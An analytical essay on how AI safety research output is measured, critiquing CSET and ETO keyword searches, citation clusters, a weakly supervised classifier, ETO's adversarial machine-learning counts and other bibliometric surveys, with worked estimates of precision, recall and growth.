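Toney and Probasco argued for using the two methods together. Keywords identify the clusters worth examining, and citations then bring in relevant papers that contain none of the keywords. Such papers make up half of the main cluster on adversarial examples. Clusters also help when a keyword has more than one meaning. About half of the highly cited "safety" papers were off the subject, but the cluster where "safety" was the most frequent term was about testing deep-learning systems. The five clusters where "security" ranked first were also relevant, and covered subjects such as backdoors in neural networks and attacks on robots.

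Toney and Probasco checked this by reading the titles of each cluster's core papers, which they chose by age, citations and links to the rest of the cluster. A random sample, like the one Toner and Acharya read, would have been a better test of precision. Toney and Probasco accepted that some papers in the 18 clusters aren't explicitly about trustworthy AI, and that relevant research exists elsewhere.

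Another CSET study partly supports their argument. *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) tested ways of finding AI papers in general on 88,305 papers from top AI conferences. A keyword search found 50% of them, citation clusters found 76%, and a trained classifier found 81%, though the classifier had seen many of the papers in training. Clusters may work less well for research on robustness to distribution shift, which may not fill whole clusters as AI research does.

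The classifier also failed to recognise some conference papers as AI, including a 2014 paper on recovering from selection bias. Selection bias is a form of distribution shift in which the data someone collects don't represent the population they want to study. CSET had used an earlier version of the classifier to choose the 2.3 million papers for its study of trustworthy AI, so it may have excluded some work on distribution shift before the word search began.

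## A trained classifier with a broad definition: the Emerging Technology Observatory

A classifier that labels papers one at a time can, in principle, find the robustness research that citation clusters miss because it is spread thinly across machine learning. CSET's data team trained one for AI safety, and the results appear in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Research Almanac*, a website of research statistics that ETO last updated on 11 August 2026. The current edition implies about 56,000 safety articles from 2019 to 2024, around 3% of AI research. ETO's definition of safety explicitly includes robustness and generalisation, but its accuracy figures are for safety articles as a whole, so they don't show how well the classifier identifies papers on these topics.

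### What the definition includes

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems perform "their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". Because the definition refers to deployment, it covers most robustness research, and excluding that research would require rewriting the definition. ETO explains that a system's test results during development may not show how it will perform in use, because the data may differ from the training data (distribution shift) and somebody may feed it malicious inputs (adversarial attack).

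Under the Observatory's "rules of thumb", research on adversarial inputs, generalisation, distribution shift and noisy or corrupted data ordinarily counts as safety research. So does research on explainability, bias, reward specification, alignment with human values, monitoring and control, testing in deployment environments, and systems that work well with people. The last category would probably include many of the papers on robots learning from people that Toner and Acharya considered borderline.

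Some of the exclusions deal with problems that CSET had in its word search. Research that uses AI to solve safety problems in other fields, such as crime prevention, doesn't count, which rules out the papers on safety-helmet detectors. Safety also has to be an article's main subject, so a short impact assessment in an otherwise unrelated article isn't enough. By the same reasoning, neither is a robustness score in a paper about federated learning.

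ETO also excludes research agendas. Taken literally, this rule leaves out *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, two of the papers that made robustness part of the field.

Two other rules affect the size of the count more. Research on making AI systems more accurate or efficient in general probably doesn't qualify. ETO's example is a new variant of gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model during training. ETO accepts that accuracy is relevant to robustness but considers the connection too indirect. Articles that present higher benchmark scores as critical evidence of their value are also "less likely" to meet the definition.

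### Applying the rules to one kind of paper

Researchers in domain generalisation try to train a model on data from several sources so that it also works on data from a new source. In a typical paper, they might train an image classifier on photographs, paintings and cartoons, test it on sketches, and report that a new method is two percentage points more accurate than the best earlier one.

ETO's list of included topics covers this paper under both generalisation and distribution shift. But the paper's main evidence is a benchmark score, and its method might just increase accuracy in general. It is also hard to name a real-world deployment in which a classifier trained on cartoons has to recognise sketches.

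ETO's rules don't settle the matter, and two careful readers could easily disagree. Listed topics "ordinarily" count and benchmark-driven articles are "less likely" to, and ETO doesn't rank one rule above the other. Its default is to reject an article if its argument, subject or relevance to AI is unclear, but all three are clear here.

ETO's staff read only titles and abstracts, so their decision might depend on how the researchers introduced the work. The same method and experiments sound like safety research if the abstract begins with a hospital whose new scanner causes a diagnostic model to make errors, but like ordinary machine learning if it begins with record results on four benchmarks.

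Papers on adversarial examples raise this difficulty less often. A new defence also needs a benchmark score, but that score measures accuracy under attack, which few readers would mistake for general accuracy. The rules therefore probably admit research on adversarial examples more consistently than research on generalisation.

### From 2,806 labelled articles to a classifier

Staff at the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) started by collecting articles that might concern safety. Some came from the AI articles in the Merged Academic Corpus, a database of over 280 million scholarly articles that CSET and ETO maintain, and others from recent conferences, workshops and repositories relevant to safety. ETO reports that its staff labelled 2,806 of these by hand as safety or not safety. Other CSET researchers independently relabelled 256 of them and agreed with the first label 75% of the time.

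That is less agreement than it may seem, because people who labelled at random would also agree fairly often. ETO's accuracy figures imply that about 31% of the articles in its test set were safety research. If both groups of readers gave the safety label to 31% of articles, they would agree by chance on 0.31² + 0.69², or 57%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance, is then

κ = (0.75 − 0.57) ÷ (1 − 0.57) ≈ 0.42,

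where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. By the usual conventions 0.42 is moderate. ETO doesn't say which topics caused the disagreements, though domain generalisation seems a likely one.

The 2,806 labels were too few to train the kind of model ETO wanted, so the team used weak supervision. In this method, developers write rules, called labelling functions, that automatically label each article "safety" or "not safety", or leave it unlabelled. One rule might label an article "safety" if its abstract contains "adversarial example", and another might label articles from before a certain year "not safety". Software then combines the results for each article into a weak label, which takes almost no effort to produce but is sometimes wrong.

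ETO added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles to its 2,806 and used 15% of the collection to develop the rules, 70% to train the model and 15% to test the finished model. Of the final 83 rules, 69 matched words, text patterns or dates in an article's title, abstract, venue or year of publication. The other 14 used groups that software had created by sorting titles and abstracts by their language. At least one rule voted on 99% of the development articles, and each article received 5.3 votes on average. The rules conflicted on 10.5% of articles.

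Several mediocre rules can together produce a fairly good label. As a simplified example, suppose an article is equally likely to be safety research or not, and each rule is right 74% of the time, the lowest precision ETO accepted. One vote for safety makes the odds 0.74 to 0.26, or about 2.8 to 1. Two votes make them about 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%. If a third rule votes against, it cancels one of those votes and the probability returns to 74%.

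This arithmetic assumes that the rules' errors are independent, which is often false. A rule that finds "robust" in the title and another that finds "robustness" in the abstract provide nearly the same evidence. If both match a paper that mentions robustness only as a selling point, the software may assign a wrong label with high confidence. ETO gives the number of its rules but not their wording, so a reader can't tell how many mention robustness or whether any mention generalisation.

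The team then trained the final model on the weak labels, using logistic regression. This method gives each feature of an article a weight, adds up the weighted features to get a score z, and turns the score into a probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 2 gives 88%. The rules already produce labels, but training a model is still useful because it can learn from words that no rule mentions. If articles about distribution shift often contain the phrase "unseen domains", the model can learn to treat that phrase as a sign of safety research. It can then find articles that a keyword search would miss, though it can also learn the rules' mistakes.

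Finally, ETO ran the classifier on every English-language AI article in the corpus. A separate classifier decides which articles are about AI, so a robustness paper has to pass both to be counted. Half of the articles in the corpus have no abstract in any language, which leaves the classifiers with very little text, and a title such as "Learning invariant features" doesn't mention deployment.

The rules about publication year could affect the growth figures. If they vote against older articles, the classifier may learn to miss more of the early safety research. Suppose it found 70% of the safety articles from 2018 and 80% of those from 2023, with the same precision in both years. ETO reports growth of 312% over that period, a multiple of 4.12. The true multiple would be 4.12 × 70 ÷ 80, or about 3.6, which is growth of 260%. ETO doesn't say which way these rules vote or how much influence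 they have, so the size of any error is unknown.

### How much the accuracy figures can support

On the hand-labelled articles set aside for testing, the classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. If it performs equally well on the whole corpus, multiplying ETO's totals by precision and dividing by recall corrects them. For the edition with about 45,000 articles, this gives 45,000 × 0.731 ÷ 0.798, or about 41,200. On this estimate, about 12,100 of the 45,000 articles (27%) don't meet ETO's definition, and the classifier missed about 8,300 that do. These errors partly offset each other, so the corrected total is only about 8% lower.

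However, the test set was small. If ETO divided its hand-labelled articles in the same proportions as the rest, the test set had about 420 articles, including about 130 on safety research. Sampling error alone would then be around seven percentage points either way for both precision and recall.

A bigger problem is that the test set contained a far higher proportion of safety research than the corpus does. ETO reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 76.3% for safety articles and an average of 82.5% for the two classes, so the score for other articles is 88.7%. These scores are consistent only if about 31% of the test articles were safety research. Of 1,000 such articles, 309 would be safety research. The classifier would correctly label 247 of these, but it would also label 91 of the other 691 as safety research, a false-positive rate of 13%.

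The classifier's false-positive rate across the corpus must be lower than the 13% found on the test articles. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI research* counts about 1.2 million AI articles from 2017 to 2022. At a 13% rate, the classifier would have wrongly labelled over 150,000 articles as safety research, but ETO's safety total for those years was only about 30,000, so the real rate must be below about 2.5%. A lower rate makes sense because many of the test articles came from venues close to safety and were harder to judge than a typical AI article.

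So the precision of 73.1% may not apply to the corpus either. The table shows what the 30,000 labels would mean at several false-positive rates, assuming recall stays at 79.8%.

| False-positive rate among other AI articles | Precision | True safety articles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 90% | 33,900 |
| 0.5% | 81% | 30,300 |
| 1% | 61% | 22,800 |
| 2% | 21% | 7,700 |

About 97% of AI articles aren't about safety, so small differences in how often the classifier mislabels them change the total a lot. Nothing ETO has published shows which row is closest to the truth. To find out, someone would have to read a random sample of the articles labelled as safety from the whole corpus, as Toner and Acharya did for their clusters.

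The classifier also matched the hand labels on about 85% of the test articles, compared with 75% agreement between the human readers. This doesn't mean that it identifies safety research better than people do, because ETO may have chosen harder articles for double labelling, or the rules may reflect the habits of the staff who did most of the labelling.

The lack of separate accuracy figures for robustness also makes it harder to remove the topic from the total. Suppose 15,000 of the labelled articles concerned robustness. If the classifier had a precision of 60% and a recall of 80% on this topic, the true number would be 11,250. With a precision of 85% and a recall of 60%, it would be 21,250. Both pairs of figures are plausible. Precision could be low if many papers use "robust" as a selling point, and recall could be low if many papers on distribution shift use other words.

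Outsiders could check some of this, because the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) publishes the classifier's labels for individual papers in OpenAlex, an open database of research. A researcher could take a list of known papers on domain generalisation and calculate the share labelled as safety. If all the papers met ETO's definition, that share would be the recall for the topic. The labels are "true", "false" or no value, and a paper has no value if the first classifier didn't identify it as AI, so the researcher could tell whether the AI classifier or the safety classifier had rejected each missing paper. The same test on adversarial-example papers would show whether the classifier does handle attacks more consistently.

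### Three editions of the count

ETO has published safety figures for three overlapping six-year periods. Entries marked with an asterisk are calculated from ETO's figures for individual countries.

| Period | Safety articles | Growth in yearly output | Share of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 315% | 2% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 312% | about 2% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000* | about 160% in the ten leading countries* | about 3%* |

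The first edition's rounded totals, 30,000 safety articles out of 1.2 million, give a share of about 2.5%, not 2%. This is an average over six years in which the share was rising. Safety output grew to 4.15 times its 2017 level by 2022, while AI research as a whole grew to 2.21 times, so safety's share almost doubled. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) gives totals of around 1,800 safety articles in the first year and over 7,000 in the last. If AI research grew at a steady rate, safety's share rose from about 1.4% in 2017 to about 2.6% in 2022.

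In 2025 the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* moved the period forward by a year, dropping 2017 and adding 2023, and the total rose by 15,000 articles. ETO reported an especially big jump in 2023, but some of the increase probably came from older articles that had been missing from the first edition. The 2017 total was about 1,800, so if nothing else had changed, 2023 alone would have had about 16,800 safety articles, more than twice as many as 2022. ETO warns that its data for the latest two years may be well short of complete and that it keeps adding articles to earlier years.

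For the 2019 to 2024 edition, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* gives totals for several subjects, including large language models and self-driving technology, but not for AI safety. The country figures allow an estimate of the safety total. The Observatory lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors and rounds their share to 21%. The unrounded share is between 20.5% and 21.5%, so the total is between about 55,000 and 57,700. The German figures, 2,588 articles and 5%, lower the upper limit to about 57,500.

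ETO's table of highly cited articles gives a narrower range for the total. Highly cited articles are the top 10% of each year's articles by citations, so they should make up about a tenth of all safety articles. American authors have 1,643 of them, or 30%, and Chinese authors have 916, or 16%. Both percentages round correctly only if there are between about 5,550 and 5,570 highly cited articles, which implies a total of around 55,600 safety articles.

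The same method gives the total number of AI articles. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counts 459,932 with Chinese authors, or 25%, and 261,681 with American authors, or 14%. Together with the figures for other countries, these suggest a total of between 1.80 and 1.88 million, and about 3% of those articles are on safety. The 2% that people still quote is therefore out of date, even by ETO's own definition and with the same kind of classifier.

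Overall growth is harder to work out because the current edition reports growth by country: 66% for the United States, 365% for China and 1,481% for India, which started from very few articles. If output in each of the ten leading countries grew at a steady rate, their combined output rose from about 3,200 articles a year in 2019 to about 8,300 in 2024, or by around 160%. This is only a rough guide to the whole field, because it counts some international papers more than once and the ten countries account for at most 57% of the articles. Safety research grew faster than AI research in all nine countries that appear on both of ETO's top-ten lists. In France, for example, safety research grew by 109% and AI research by 11%.

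The three editions do not form a single series, and the fall from 312% to about 160% does not show a slowdown, because the later period starts from a higher base and ETO changed its data between editions. American authors had about 13,500 safety articles in the second edition (30% of 45,000) but only 11,829 in the third, although their output was growing and the period had moved forward by a year. ETO had revised its data on authors' affiliations between the two editions, which probably explains the drop.

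None of the three totals comes with a breakdown by topic. The closest thing in the first edition is a list of themes from clusters ETO found with the Map of Science: data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and out-of-distribution detection. Two of the five are about robustness. But ETO searched for clusters that were especially prominent and fast-growing, so the list doesn't show what share of the total these themes make up. ETO has since begun to count adversarial machine learning separately, which allows a better estimate.

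### The 2% without its definition

ETO calls its definition very broad and its totals estimates. Most reports that repeated the 2% figure left out what it covered. OODA Loop's *Inside the AI research boom* (2024), a summary of a story by the news site Axios, gives the 2% and 315% figures without a definition.

Semafor, which first reported the figures, told its readers that ETO had counted more than research on existential risk. Its example of the broader material was bias, and it didn't mention robustness or generalisation, so a reader would probably conclude that the 30,000 papers were a mixture of existential risk and fairness research. The article also suggested that 30,000 papers sounded like a significant number for such a new technology. Readers might find the number less significant if they knew that it could include a paper on classifying sketches.

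DailyAI did better, listing robustness among the subjects of the 2%, alongside safety, ethics and governance. It also discussed both a future general intelligence with its own goals and the bias, privacy violations and misuse of today's narrow systems, a range closer to what ETO measured. But it didn't mention generalisation or distribution shift.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science* in May 2024, estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications are on safety. It cited Toner and Acharya's brief and ETO's Almanac, and did not define safety. Some of the range comes from combining two different quantities, rather than from uncertainty about a single one. Toner and Acharya's count includes almost no work on distribution shift, while ETO's definition covers around ten topics and names distribution shift as one of them.

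Bengio and colleagues used the estimate to argue that society puts far too little effort into safety, and they asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A broad count fits that request fairly well, since their list of research problems includes unpredictable behaviour in new situations and methods for reducing bias. But their main concern is highly capable systems that act on their own, and many of the articles ETO counts are about image classifiers or credit scoring. Limiting the definition to those highly capable systems would give a smaller share of the same articles, and so a stronger argument for more spending.

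## ETO's separate count of adversarial machine learning

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) doesn't break down its safety total by topic, but in 2026 it added a page to the Research Almanac on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. For 2019 to 2024, ETO counts 8,984 articles on the subject with Chinese authors (27% of the world total) and 6,064 with American authors (18%). The world total, inferred from these percentages and ETO's figures for highly cited articles, is about 33,400.

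ETO's safety total for the same years is about 55,600. The numbers for China and India show that many of the 33,400 articles are not in that total, even though ETO's definition of safety includes research on adversarial inputs. If nearly all of them were included, they would make up about 60% of the total.

### How ETO selects the articles

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) has separate classifiers for several subjects, including safety, cybersecurity and robotics, and it uses a language model to find articles on chips and on language models themselves. Its documentation describes no such method for adversarial machine learning, so the new page probably relies on ETO's general system for sorting research into fields and topics.

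Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, explain how that system works. For each topic, they took the text of its Wikipedia page and of the page's references, and turned it into an embedding, a list of 250 numbers that represents what a text is about. They also made an embedding of each article's title and abstract, and then calculated the cosine similarity between the two:

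similarity = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a is the topic's embedding and b is the article's. The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. With only two numbers in each list, a topic at (3, 4) and an article at (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. Aiken and colleagues scored 207 million publications against more than 1,100 fields and topics, which took about 230 billion of these calculations.

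Each article then receives its three highest-scoring fields and, within those fields, its three highest-scoring topics. Aiken and colleagues mention no minimum score, so an article mainly about generating images could count as adversarial machine learning even if that was only its third-best match. The page may also combine several topics, like the autonomy page that the Emerging Technology Observatory launched at the same time, which covers self-driving technology, multi-agent systems and related topics.

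The safety classifier is stricter than the topic system. It counts an article only if ETO's AI classifier has first identified it as AI research and safety is its main subject. The topic system instead assigns articles to the field of AI by their similarity to Wikipedia text, so the adversarial count might include articles that the safety classifier never processed.

Nobody has published an error rate for the adversarial page. Aiken and colleagues report a precision of 80% and a recall of 75% for the cybersecurity classifier. They checked the field scores only in general ways, for example by confirming that computer science is closer to engineering than biology is to political science. ETO considers the scores reliable in aggregate but accepts that they are sometimes wrong for individual articles.

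### More adversarial articles than safety articles

Eight countries appear in both of ETO's top-ten lists. The table shows ETO's figures for adversarial machine learning alongside its figures for safety.

| Country | Adversarial articles | Growth | Safety articles | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8,984 | 105% | 6,772 | 365% |
| United States | 6,064 | −9% | 11,829 | 66% |
| India | 3,848 | 395% | 2,327 | 1,481% |
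| United Kingdom | 1,405 | 23% | 2,471 | 119% |
| Australia | 1,013 | 89% | 1,186 | 177% |
| Germany | 905 | −13% | 2,588 | 139% |
| Canada | 867 | 42% | 1,486 | 137% |
| Japan | 710 | 12% | 931 | 130% |

An article can be in both counts, but the overlap can't be larger than the smaller count. China has 6,772 safety articles, so at least 2,212 of its adversarial articles (25%) must be outside the safety count. For India the minimum is 1,521, or 40%. For the United States it is zero, because all 6,064 adversarial articles could be among the 11,829 safety articles.

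The true numbers of adversarial machine learning articles outside the safety count are almost certainly much higher. China's could be as low as 2,212 only if every Chinese safety article were about adversarial machine learning, with none on bias, explainability or alignment. If half of China's safety articles were about adversarial machine learning, about 5,600 of its adversarial articles (62%) would be outside the safety count. The same assumption for India gives about 2,700 (70%).

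Much of the mismatch comes from the earlier years. If each count grew at a steady rate, China had about 1,020 adversarial articles and 460 safety articles in 2019, so at least 55% of the adversarial articles were outside the safety count. By 2024 it had about 2,080 adversarial articles and 2,130 safety articles, so all the adversarial articles could have been in the safety count. For India, the minimum share outside the safety count fell from about 74% to 17% over the same period.

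### Missed papers or an over-inclusive topic?

The safety classifier may have missed many articles that meet ETO's definition. It found 79.8% of the safety articles in its test set, but it could do worse on papers about attacks and defences, which often present their results as benchmark scores. Changes in vocabulary might also explain why the gap was widest in 2019. Early papers on adversarial examples used words associated with trustworthy AI less often, so a classifier trained partly on keywords might have missed more of them.

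Missed papers can't explain everything, though, unless the classifier's recall was well below 79.8%. India has only 2,327 articles labelled as safety, on all topics combined. Even if all of them were adversarial, at 79.8% recall no more than about 2,920 of India's 3,848 adversarial articles could meet the safety definition (2,327 ÷ 0.798), which leaves over 900 that don't.

The adversarial topic is probably too inclusive. The Emerging Technology Observatory excludes from safety any research that uses AI to solve security problems elsewhere, such as detecting cyber intrusions, and most work on privacy-preserving machine learning. But articles on these subjects share many words with articles on attacking AI systems, so a method that compares articles with Wikipedia text could easily misclassify them. For example, China's State Grid Corporation, an electricity company, is among the ten companies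 with the most adversarial articles, and some of its 36 articles may be about using AI to protect the grid rather than protecting AI.

Generative adversarial networks, which developers train against each other to produce images, are another likely source of confusion. Most research on them isn't about attacks. They were very popular in 2019, but researchers have since shifted towards other methods. If the topic includes many of these articles, that would help explain both the early gap in China and the 9% fall in the United States. The fall is otherwise surprising, because language models have given researchers many new systems to attack.

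The total of 33,400 also looks high compared with the 16,503 papers on the list that Nicholas Carlini started and Waseda University continued, although that list covers a narrower subject and uses different sources.

Over-inclusion probably explains more of the gap than missed papers do, at least in India. China's safety total would need to rise by a third if all 2,212 of the Chinese articles were safety papers that the classifier had missed, but it could already be right if none of them met ETO's definition.

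### American growth without adversarial papers

In all eight countries, safety research grew faster than adversarial research. Removing adversarial papers from the safety count should therefore raise its growth rate, and the growth identity gives an estimate of how much. Solved for the rest of the field, it is

g_rest = (G − w × g_adv) ÷ (1 − w),

where G is the growth of all safety articles, g_adv is the growth of the adversarial ones among them, and w is their share of safety articles in 2019. For the United States, G is 66% and g_adv is taken to be −9%. If w was 30%, the rest grew by (66 + 2.7) ÷ 0.7, or about 98%.

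ETO hasn't published w, so the table gives several possible values. The last column, which assumes steady growth in each count, shows the part of the American safety total that would disappear.

| Adversarial share of 2019 safety articles | Growth of the rest | Reduction in the 2019–2024 total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 7% |
| 30% | 98% | 22% |
| 50% | 141% | 36% |
| 70% | 241% | 51% |

The 70% row assumes, as an extreme case, that the classifier labelled practically every American adversarial article as safety. Even 50% seems too high. On the steady-growth estimate, the United States had about 1,060 adversarial articles and 1,510 safety articles in 2019, so a 50% share would mean the classifier labelled 71% of the adversarial ones as safety. The rate that year was at most about 45% for Chinese articles and 26% for Indian ones. At China's maximum rate, adversarial articles would make up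 about 32% of American safety articles in 2019. American articles may fit the definition better than Chinese ones, but growth of around 98% is more plausible than 141%, and the true figure could well be lower.

These estimates also assume that the adversarial articles inside the safety count fell by 9%, like the topic as a whole, which may not be true. Suppose the classifier labelled 40% of adversarial articles as safety in 2019 and 60% in 2024, because researchers had begun to describe their work in terms closer to its rules. The number labelled as safety would have risen by 37% (0.91 × 60 ÷ 40 = 1.37) even though the topic shrank. With a first-year share of 30%, the rest of the field would have grown by about 79%, not 98%.

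Missing data could also distort the growth figures. If ETO's database still lacked a tenth of the American articles from 2024, the actual growth would be about 1% for adversarial research and 84% for safety research.

A worldwide estimate is rougher still. Assuming steady growth in each country, yearly adversarial output rose by about 70% in the ten countries that lead in adversarial research, from around 3,200 articles to 5,600, and yearly safety output rose by about 160% in the ten that lead in safety research. If adversarial papers were 30% of safety papers in 2019, the rest of safety research grew by about 200%.

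### How to measure the overlap

Anyone with some programming experience could replace much of this guesswork with a direct count. The safety labels that ETO publishes for OpenAlex come in a dataset called the "overlay", and OpenAlex has its own topic called "Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning". Combining the two takes five steps:

1. Download the overlay. The version that CSET (2026) released on 25 May is a 2.8-gigabyte file with one row for each publication.
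2. Ask OpenAlex for all articles, reviews and preprints from 2019 to 2024 that have "Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning" as their primary topic. OpenAlex requires a key for automated requests, but it is free.
3. Match the two lists by OpenAlex's identification numbers.
4. Count how many publications have the safety label "true", how many have "false" and how many have none. Where there is none, the separate AI label shows the reason, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory: "false" means that the AI classifier rejected the publication, and no label means that it had no English title or abstract to read.
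5. Read a random sample from each group and decide which publications meet ETO's definition. With 200 from each, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points.

The fifth step would distinguish safety papers the classifier missed from papers that don't belong in a safety count. Suppose the search finds 10,000 publications, of which 5,000 have the label "true", 4,000 have "false" and 1,000 have none. Readers decide that 90% of the first group, 60% of the second and 40% of the third meet the definition. The total is then 4,500 + 2,400 + 400 = 7,300 safety papers. The classifier labelled 4,500 of these "true", a recall of 62%, and 27% of the topic doesn't belong in a safety count.

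The choice of topic labels in the second step needs some care, because OpenAlex replaced its topic classifier in October 2026. The old classifier predicted which citation cluster a publication belonged to. OpenAlex's *Topics* describes the new one as a language model that chooses the topic closest to the title and abstract. On a random test set, the new classifier agreed with two AI judges on 81.7% of publications, compared with 24.8% for the old one. That test favours the new classifier, since the judges were also given only titles and abstracts. On preprints whose authors had chosen a category, the results were much closer: the new classifier matched the broader field for 83% and the old one for 75%.

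OpenAlex has kept a copy of every old label as of 5 October 2026, so a researcher could run the count with the old labels and with the new ones. A large difference would mean that the result depends on whether adversarial robustness is defined as a subject or as a group of people who cite one another. The researcher could also usefully repeat the count with publications that have adversarial robustness as their second or third topic, although OpenAlex warns that the scores for these topics can be close to zero.

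This method can test how well the safety classifier recognises adversarial research, but it can't show which of ETO's 33,400 articles are misclassified. The overlay has no column for ETO's adversarial topic, and OpenAlex defines its topic differently.

Nobody appears to have published the overlap. The closest comparison is in *Whose Safety?*, which checked its labels against an earlier classification of papers from many of the same conferences. Its safety category was narrower than the earlier one because the earlier one included robustness and explainability. Neither classification used ETO's definition.

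## Search terms: reviews and maps that start from a word list

CSET and ETO built their own database and citation map. Most other surveys of AI safety start with a keyword search in a publication index such as Scopus or Web of Science. Some search for "AI safety", which misses robustness papers that don't use the term. Others search for the field's topics, which finds more of those papers but also many unrelated ones that use the same words.

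The choice of search terms matters for the common claim that the field consists largely of ordinary engineering work on robustness and contains little about catastrophic risk. The main evidence for that claim comes from a search that used "robust" as one of three key words.

### Searching for the name

*Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) covers 608 papers from 1995 to June 2025, found by searching titles, abstracts and keywords in Scopus for "AI safety" or "safe AI". By comparison, ETO's classifier implies about 55,600 safety articles in just six of those years.

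Azmi and colleagues defined AI safety broadly and included reliable performance under attack, but their search could find a robustness paper only if its authors also used the name of the field. Even if all 608 papers were about adversarial examples, they would be less than 4% of the 16,503 papers on the list that Nicholas Carlini started. The search did find some robustness research, and Azmi and colleagues identified adversarial robustness as one of their technical themes. But that research comes from people who already describe their work as safety, so it is weak evidence of how much robustness research exists.

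Searching for the name probably distorts measured growth too, as the wording of abstracts did in CSET's search. This search found 47 papers from 2021 and 198 from 2024, but some of the increase may come from authors starting to use the phrase. A search like this is better for finding out who identifies with the field than for measuring how much relevant work people do.

### Thirteen searches with unequal conditions

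Juric, Sandic and Brcic had already searched more widely for their 2020 paper *AI safety*. They ran 13 searches in Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers from 1985 to 2019. One was for "AI safety" or "safe AI", and the others covered topics such as reward hacking, fairness and AI policy.

They adjusted the queries until precision reached about 90% in their samples. They didn't estimate recall, and the adjustments affected the two main robustness topics very differently:

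- For adversarial robustness, a paper only had to contain "adversarial examples".
- For distribution shift, it had to contain "artificial intelligence", "distributional shift", and either "generalization" or "safety".

"Adversarial examples" is distinctive enough to use as a search term on its own, unlike "distributional shift", which Toner and Acharya later left out of their search for a similar reason. Juric and colleagues kept "distributional shift" but added conditions that many relevant papers would fail. For example, a paper that used "machine learning" and "distribution shift" throughout would lack two of the required phrases.

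The queries searched all the fields in a record, which in Scopus normally include the reference list. A paper could therefore match because it cited another paper with "adversarial examples" in its title. This increases the difference between the two topics, because many heavily cited papers have those words in their titles.

Juric and colleagues reported strong growth in adversarial robustness and described distribution shift as an emerging topic. That may be true, but their queries could have given the same impression even if the two literatures had been equally large, because aiming for high precision favours topics with their own vocabulary. They found no satisfactory query for verifiability (whether people can prove that a system meets its requirements) and left the topic out.

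The 90% precision also measures whether papers matched each search's own topic, not whether they were about safety in any narrow sense. *Expert Systems with Applications* had 249 technical papers in the collection, more than any other journal, and 929 papers had "fuzzy systems" as a keyword. Juric and colleagues accepted that their queries might have made some topics look larger or smaller than they were.

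### A longer list and a language model

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conference venues between 2020 and 2025. They drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of the two fields, and 11,831 papers matched at least one. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to screen the titles and abstracts and remove papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442.

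The appendix prints about 80 of the 114 safety keywords. Those closest to robustness are "distributional shift", "out-of-distribution", "AI robustness", "adversarial testing", "testing" and "validation". The printed keywords don't include "adversarial examples", "robustness" on its own, or "generalisation" in either spelling. Toner and Acharya's list has almost the opposite gap, since it included adversarial examples but nothing on unfamiliar data.

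"Testing" and "validation" are much broader than the other keywords, because researchers in every part of machine learning use them to describe how they checked a model. Roytburg and Miller tried the keywords on 225 papers, 75 each on safety, ethics and other subjects. The safety keywords found 68 of the 75 safety papers (90.67% recall), but their false-positive rate was 41.3%, so Roytburg and Miller added the language model.

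Recall is probably lower for robustness research. The 75 safety papers came from the same surveys that supplied the keywords, so the papers were likely to use the same vocabulary. A paper on recognising objects in fog could not have been in the test if no safety survey cites it.

The test results are also hard to reconcile with the main search. The unrelated papers in the test came from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. If about 41% of such papers match a safety keyword, a similar share of all NeurIPS papers should have passed the keyword stage. Only 12.8% did (1,970 of 15,407), even with the ethics keywords included. Some of the false positives in the test may have been ethics papers, but the gap is so large that Roytburg and Miller may have applied the keywords differently in the test and the main search. If so, recall in the main search could be well below 90%.

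Gemini was told that robustness is part of AI safety and that safety concerns "advanced AI systems", but not whether an ordinary image classifier counts as advanced. Two people checked 120 of its decisions; one agreed with 109 and the other with 113. That is good agreement, but all 120 papers had already passed the keyword stage, so the check couldn't reveal what the keywords had missed. There is also no separate result for robustness papers.

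### One vision paper, four results

For each paper that remained, Roytburg and Miller calculated

score = safety keywords ÷ (safety keywords + ethics keywords).

A score of 1 means "pure safety", a score of 0 means "pure ethics", and anything in between is "mixed". The table applies this rule to four imagined abstracts about making an image recogniser more robust. It uses only the printed keywords and assumes Gemini accepts every paper it is given.

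| Relevant words in the abstract | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "robustness", "corrupted images" | none | Not collected |
| "out-of-distribution" | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 | Pure safety |
| "out-of-distribution", "facial recognition" | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 | Mixed |
| "adversarial examples", "facial recognition" | 0 ÷ 1 = 0 | Pure ethics |

In the last and oddest result, a paper about glasses that fool a face recogniser would count as pure ethics, because "facial recognition" is an ethics keyword and "adversarial examples" is not a safety keyword. Gemini also had instructions to choose between safety and ethics, but the score depends only on the keywords.

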